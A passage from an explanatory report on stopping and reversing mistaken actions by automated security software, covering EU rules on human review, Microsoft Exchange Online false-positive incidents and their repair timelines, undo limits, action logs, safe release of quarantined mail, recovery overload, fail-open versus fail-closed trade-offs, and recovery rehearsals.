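Isolating an employee's laptop for an hour probably isn't a "similarly significant" effect. Dismissing someone because DLP software classified an email as a data leak would be a much clearer case. Having a person approve every verdict without looking doesn't avoid the rule, because guidelines from European data protection authorities require meaningful human involvement by someone with the authority to change the decision. An analyst with automation bias and ten seconds per case might not meet that standard.

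The Digital Services Act regulates online services that carry other people's content. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes content or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automated means. Article 20 requires online platforms, apart from small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after such a decision. Platforms must reverse wrong decisions without undue delay. Qualified staff must supervise the complaint process, and complaints may not be decided solely by automated means. A user who still disagrees can turn to a certified dispute settlement body under Article 21.

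If software alone rejected Hanson's appeal, that would be hard to reconcile with Article 20 of the DSA, which covers her because she runs her business from Portugal. The DSA's complaint rules may cover a Blogger site but not a Gmail inbox, because private email falls outside its definition of an online platform. The DSA also doesn't apply when the invented company restricts its own employees' laptops and accounts.

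The company could still copy the complaint procedure. An employee who loses access would get a message on their phone with the reason and a number to call, and whoever answers could reverse the action. The company would count justified complaints by the rule and model version that caused them, so that three about the same rule in one morning would set off an alarm.

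## How to stop the system and undo its actions

Three justified complaints in one morning can be enough for the hypothetical company to identify the faulty rule. But the rule keeps running until someone stops it, and employees it has already locked out stay locked out even after it stops.

### The order of work

The company should work in this order:

1. Stop new actions. The SOC switches the faulty rule or model to logging only. If nobody knows which one is at fault, all automatic containment waits for approval.
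2. Stop distribution. The company withdraws the update from its central service and stops passing the verdict to outside vendors and to its training data.
3. Restore the last-known-good version, and check on the machines themselves that they are running it.
4. Find every affected item.
5. Reverse the actions, starting with the machines that others depend on.
6. Verify that people can work again and that the software hasn't caught the same items a second time.

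The first two steps come before any diagnosis because, in the earlier example, a faulty update reaches another 833 machines every minute. Requiring approval slows the response to real attacks, so the company needs extra analysts on duty until it lifts the restriction. If the new file crashes machines, switching to logging only isn't enough, and the company has to remove the file.

Analysts should change a faulty rule before undoing its actions, because the rule would otherwise catch the released items again. Microsoft recommends a different order for false positives on individual machines, in which analysts classify the alerts and review the actions taken, then define exclusions, submit the file for analysis and adjust the settings. This order works for one wrongly quarantined file, but when one defect has hit thousands of machines, an analyst who restores the files before changing the rule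 may have to restore them twice.

### Why the old model does not release the mail

A mail filter usually scores a message once, when it arrives. If the score is high enough, the filter moves the message to quarantine or the junk folder and records the new location. Replacing the model changes the scores of later messages, but the filter doesn't automatically rescore the messages it moved. Someone has to start a separate job to release or rescore them.

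In 2021, a change Microsoft had made sent incoming mail to junk folders. According to CyberTalk (2021), Microsoft reverted the change, saw that email delivery was working, and then began reprocessing the misdirected messages.

A verdict that software looks up at each use is easier to correct. With Safe Links, for example, a corrected verdict also applies to the links in last year's messages. The company should find out which of its products store the result of a verdict and which look up the verdict each time, because only the stored results need a separate release.

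### How long the Exchange Online repairs took

On 25 April 2025 at 09:24 UTC, a machine-learning model in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service, began marking legitimate messages from Gmail accounts as spam because they resembled messages used in spam attacks. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* reports that Microsoft confirmed on 1 May at 16:31 UTC that it had returned to the previous model. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's list of current faults, still listed the problem that day. The repair therefore took up to six days and seven hours, but the public updates don't show how much of that time was spent noticing the problem, diagnosing it and replacing the model.

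Microsoft based its announcement on measurements taken after the model's return. Those measurements are good evidence that new mail was arriving, but an invoice that went to a junk folder on 28 April could still have been there on 2 May. The final update, as Digitpatrox quotes it, doesn't mention moving such messages back.

Accounts also differ on where the messages went. Digitpatrox mentions the junk folder, which users can search themselves, while BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) mentions quarantine, where an administrator may have to release the messages. An administrator in the forum thread *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish* found that the same message reached one recipient and went into quarantine for another. A search for affected mail therefore has to check every recipient's copy.

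Until the model was back, customers could write their own rules to let Gmail messages through. Such rules work quickly but also let in phishing from Gmail accounts, so they need an expiry date, as suppression rules do.

The February 2026 fault took longer, about seven and a half days. A new rule for recognising phishing links began quarantining legitimate mail on 5 February at 00:26 UTC, and Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026) gives the end as 12 February at 14:00 UTC, after the release of a last "small portion" of messages.

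| Date | Known progress |
|---|---|
| Thursday 5 February | The rule starts quarantining legitimate mail, and Microsoft acknowledges the problem |
| Saturday 7 February | Some users have their messages back, and Microsoft is checking that it has unblocked the legitimate addresses |
| Monday 9 February | Engineers are still reviewing and restoring messages |
| Thursday 12 February | Microsoft confirms the release of the remaining messages |

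Ubirata Online's *Exchange Online flags legitimate emails as phishing* covers the Saturday update, and Expert Insights' *Microsoft Investigates Exchange Online Issue Causing False Phishing Alerts* (2026) covers the situation on Monday. At least 60% of the incident's duration therefore came after the release of messages began.

Reviewing the mail was only one cause of the delay. *Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary report, which attributes the fault to a logic error that flagged thousands of legitimate addresses. Further bugs in the system that distributes security signatures delayed the rollback. The public notices don't give the time when the rule stopped, so nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much of the week was spent stopping it and how much was spent releasing mail.

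The start time is uncertain too. *Microsoft Exchange Online Flags Customers Legitimate Email as Phishing* (2026) gives 10:31 Eastern time, 15 hours later than the start time in Microsoft's final notice. If the later time is when Microsoft opened the incident, Microsoft took 15 hours to notice the problem.

### A second fault behind the first

Microsoft published more detailed times for an incident on 4 September 2026, when Exchange Online delayed mail to and from other organisations. IsDown's *Users may experience delays sending and receiving email messages from external domains* (2026) reproduces Microsoft's updates.

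| Time (UTC) | Event | Minutes since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Delays begin | 0 |
| 10:21 | Microsoft publishes its first notice | 81 |
| 11:59 | It has identified an anti-spam model as the cause, and is exempting affected senders while it disables the model | 179 |
| 13:28 | New mail flows normally by Microsoft's measurements | 268 |
| 14:33 | Microsoft finds that another anti-spam rule is still delaying some mail | 333 |
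| About 16:10 | The incident ends | About 430 |

At 13:28, the measurements and many customers indicated that the problem was over. Microsoft found the second rule only because it followed up a few complaints and traced individual messages. The invented company should likewise keep an incident open until someone has explained the remaining complaints, even if the overall figures look normal.

Most of the delayed mail did not need to be released, because the filter had answered the sending servers with a temporary error, which tells a server to keep the message and try again. Senders had to resend only the messages that their servers had given up on, typically after 24 to 72 hours. Suped's *Microsoft resolves Exchange Online external email delays* (2026) advises against resending everything at once, because this creates duplicates and adds load. It also suggests watching the age of the oldest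 message in the queue, because a queue can get shorter while a few messages remain stuck.

### What staff can undo

Many actions leave something behind after staff have reversed them.

| Effect | What staff can do | What remains | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined file | Put it back, often on many machines at once | Lost working time and missed program runs | Keep the original file, its location and its permissions |
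| Disabled account | Enable it and restore its access rights | Missed work, and sessions that the user has to start again | Record the account's earlier state, and keep emergency administrator accounts |
| Missed message | Deliver it late | Missed deadlines and expired login codes | Hold messages instead of deleting them, and agree on another channel for urgent ones |
| Deleted record | Restore a copy, if one exists | Changes made since the copy, and deletions in connected systems | Delay deletion, and take snapshots |
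| Disclosed data | Close access and ask recipients to delete their copies | Copies that nobody can find, and what people have read | Require approval before data leaves, and log every recipient |
| Report to the police | Send a correction | An investigation that the company can't stop | Have a person decide, state the uncertainty, and agree on a contact for corrections |

Microsoft Defender has an Undo button for many of the actions in the first two rows. The actions Microsoft lists as reversible include isolating a machine, containing a user, quarantining a file, removing a registry key, stopping a service, disabling a driver and removing a scheduled task. Staff can undo several actions of the same type together and release one file from quarantine on many machines at once.

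The list is incomplete because Defender can also end a running program automatically, and starting the program again wouldn't bring back unsaved work. Microsoft warns that nobody can undo actions taken through Live Response, which analysts use to work directly on a remote machine. It also says that a file wrongly quarantined by its antivirus program can return after the machine restarts. At the invented company, that could mean 50,000 restarts, some of them on servers that must not restart during the day.

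For email, Microsoft's *How to report false positives/negatives in automated investigation and response capabilities* explains that only reversible actions have an Undo button. Microsoft distinguishes soft deletion, which leaves a message recoverable for a time, from hard deletion. A company can let software soft-delete messages on its own and leave hard deletion to people.

A snapshot is a copy of data as it was at one moment. Suppose the company takes one every four hours, and a faulty job deletes 10,000 customer records three hours after the last one. Restoring the whole database would bring the records back but lose three hours of everyone's work, so staff should restore only the deleted records from the snapshot. The company must also keep snapshots for longer than it may take to notice an error. JPMorgan took about four months to notice its deleted emails, and by then snapshots kept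 for 30 days would no longer have contained them.

Disclosure is harder to reverse. In April 2025, Microsoft's filter wrongly flagged links to Adobe documents for two days. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, users uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files to ANY.RUN, a service that opens suspicious files in an isolated environment. The files contained sensitive data from hundreds of companies. ANY.RUN made the analyses private, but this couldn't retrieve any copies that others had already taken. Microsoft corrected the addresses, but this had no effect on the uploads. A company can prevent such leaks by giving employees a private analysis service.

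Once a company has sent a report to the police, it cannot control what they do with it. Suppose software mistakes an approved backup for data theft and automatically reports the employee who ran it. The company can withdraw the accusation the next morning, but if officers have already seized the employee's phone, they decide when to return it. A few hours' delay rarely matters in such a case, so the software should only prepare the report and leave a person to decide whether to send it.

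### A log that makes reversal possible

To find every affected item, the company needs to log each action and its time, the machine, account or file it affected, that item's state beforehand, and the exact version of the model, rule and detection file used. Microsoft's *The Action center* describes a column that shows where each action came from, such as an analyst acting manually on a machine or an email. The company needs more detail than this, because a label such as "antivirus" wouldn't distinguish a faulty version from the good one before it.

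Suppose version 8.2 of a model disabled 2,000 accounts on Monday morning. The log shows that 40 were already disabled because the employees had left. Another detector, which doesn't use the model, had found signs of theft in 15 others. Re-enabling all 2,000 would reopen the accounts of 40 former employees and possibly return 15 accounts to thieves. The company can re-enable the other 1,945 automatically, leave the 40 disabled and have analysts review the 15.

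If two rules quarantine the same file, the software should record each rule as a separate reason, so that withdrawing one does not release the file while the other still applies. The company also needs to list the machines that were switched off during the repair and apply the correction when they are switched back on.

The log records only the software's own actions. To trace the effects on other products, the company uses the map of the verdict's path. If labels were wrong, it also has to recalculate every table that inherited them. The company should store a copy of the log that people can read without the security software or any account the software can disable.

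### Releasing phishing along with the invoices

A faulty rule also catches some real threats. Suppose it quarantined 60,000 of the invented company's messages, and 1% of them, or 600, are phishing. Releasing everything would deliver those 600 messages to employees, who may trust them more than usual because they have just learned that the quarantine was a mistake.

The company can instead rescan all the messages with the restored model. If the model catches 95% of phishing and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless mail, it will hold 570 phishing messages and 59 harmless ones. The company can release the rest automatically, but these will include 30 phishing messages that the model missed. Analysts then have 629 messages to read instead of 60,000.

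The 95% may be too optimistic. Microsoft wrote the February rule to find phishing that its earlier rules missed, so the old version may miss the real threats among the quarantined messages. If it caught only half, 300 would get through. Checking the messages against current lists of dangerous addresses would catch some of these, because other defenders may have reported the addresses during the week. The company can also release mail from long-standing correspondents first, so that most invoices are delivered while analysts review the rest. This is only a way to set priorities, since an attacker may have taken over a supplier's account.

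Attackers exploit the recovery. iTnews' *Phishers quick to exploit extended M365 outage* reports that after a Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026, attackers sent fake notices that quoted the genuine incident number. Some claimed that messages held during the outage would disappear within 24 hours unless the recipient clicked to restore them. Such notices are easier to recognise if the company releases mail centrally and tells employees in advance that they never need to click anything.

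### Overload when everything returns

That outage shows how recovery can fail, though it didn't involve a wrong verdict. Microsoft had distributed a software defect in July without noticing any effect. On 12 November, a shift in traffic triggered the defect, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers in a network gateway had stopped responding. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that servers that came back received so much waiting traffic that they failed again.

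El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) describes the eventual repair. Engineers worked through the servers in groups, taking each one out of service, restarting it, applying the correction, restarting it again and returning it to use. Microsoft also extended Exchange Online's retry period for messages from 24 to 48 hours, and found no permanently lost business messages.

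The invented company could cause a similar overload by reconnecting all its laptops at once. Suppose its login servers handle 100 logins a second and each laptop retries after 30 seconds without an answer. If 50,000 laptops reconnect together, the servers can answer only 3,000 before the rest retry, and the servers may waste time on requests that have already timed out. If the company instead reconnects 2,500 laptops every 30 seconds, the servers need to handle only about 83 logins a second, and all the laptops are back online in ten minutes.

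### When the repair needs the broken system

Many customers couldn't reach Defender during the November outage, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). A customer who needed the Undo button that evening might not have been able to open the page it was on. An isolated laptop may also be unable to receive the command that releases it, as in the VPN case described earlier. Repairing the DigiCert certificates also depended on a working update channel.

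The company should therefore keep a second way to stop automatic actions and release the most important servers, with instructions and passwords stored outside the main system. It should also check who has permission to use it. Microsoft lets only two kinds of senior administrator undo file quarantines. doedoedoe (2024), in *Defender XDR*, asked how to give that permission to the local administrators of six sites, who could manage their own machines but not reverse a quarantine. This restriction protects against an intruder releasing malware, but it may leave nobody on duty at night who can restore a file.

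A last-known-good version is also harder to use when it is old. Microsoft's usual tools couldn't quickly reverse a change that was more than three months old, so engineers had to write an update that returned only the connection-handling code to its earlier state. A detection model from July would lack everything the company had added by November. Cloudflare could easily restore an earlier bot file because it produced a new one every few minutes. The invented company should keep several past versions and be able to turn off a single rule without replacing the rest.

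### Whether to fail open or closed

When a filter stops working, the software still has to handle the items the filter would normally check. On 24 January 2026, Gmail's spam checks had high failure rates for four hours and 53 minutes. Gmail largely failed open, delivering messages with a banner warning that it had not scanned them for spam, according to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026). After the checks recovered, some users had delays of up to ten minutes. Google also said that incorrect spam warnings might remain on messages received before the repair, according to Gulf News' *Google says Gmail issue is fixed*. A message with a stored warning, like a quarantined message, doesn't change when the filter recovers.

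Failing open was probably reasonable for a service that carries login codes and medical appointments, and the banner gave users some protection. The invented company can estimate the costs for its own mail. Suppose one message in 1,000 is phishing, and one in 100 delivered phishing messages leads to an attack that costs $20,000. Delivering an unscanned message then costs an average of 0.001 × 0.01 × $20,000 = $0.20. If holding a message costs $0.05 an hour, holding it for four hours costs as much as delivering it unscanned.

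Holding the mail costs less than delivering it immediately only if the outage lasts less than four hours. Nobody knows the length in advance, but if the company holds each message for up to four hours and then delivers it with a warning, it pays at most $0.40 per message, twice what it would have paid if it had known the length. The company can deliver messages from its bank or hospital partners sooner because delaying them costs more.

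The same calculation leads to different choices for other controls. A login check for administrators should fail closed, because one intruder could switch off every other defence, and the emergency accounts keep the company from locking itself out. While DLP is broken, it might block files with the highest label and only log the others. For malware detection on laptops, going back to the last-known-good file is usually better than failing open or closed. An attacker can get past a control that fails open by breaking it, so the company should treat the failure as an urgent alert.

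### A rehearsal on 500 machines

The invented company can test its recovery with a harmless program of its own. It installs the program on 500 machines, including every important type, and creates 100 test accounts and 1,000 test messages, 20 of which imitate phishing. It then releases a rule that wrongly quarantines the program, disables the accounts and holds all the messages. The rule can act only on these test items, and sharing with outside vendors is turned off. One person outside the SOC has the full list of 1,600 items and can end the exercise at any time.

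The on-call team knows that rehearsals take place but not when. Some should happen at night, when fewer people can respond, and at least one a year should start with the main security console unavailable. During a rehearsal, analysts outside the on-call team keep handling real alerts.

| What to measure | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Time from the first alarm to the last new action | Ten minutes or less |
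| Time from the first alarm until no more machines receive the rule | 15 minutes or less |
| Affected items found in the log | All 1,600, including any machines that are switched off |
| Speed of reversal | At least 210 machines a minute |
| Imitation phishing released | None of 20 |
| Items caught again within a day | None |
| Users' experience | In a sample of 50, everyone can open the program and read the released mail |
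| Recovery without the main console | The team stops the rule and releases ten test servers within 30 minutes |

The speed is based on the aim of repairing 50,000 machines in four hours, which requires about 208 a minute. If the team takes ten minutes to restore the 500 test machines, repairing the whole company's machines at that speed would take almost 17 hours. Reaching 210 a minute in the rehearsal wouldn't prove that the servers could sustain that speed for four hours, so the company should test their capacity separately with simulated requests.

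Overlooking even two of the 500 machines matters, because the same fault could leave 200 of 50,000 unrepaired. The phishing test is weaker evidence, because the team could pass it and still release up to about 14% of such messages in a real incident. Similarly, a team that fails one rehearsal in four on average could still pass ten in a row.

After a failed rehearsal, the company can limit the software to changes its staff can reverse. A team that restores 50 machines a minute can restore 12,000 in four hours. Until the team gets faster, no rule should be able to change more than 12,000 machines without a person's approval.
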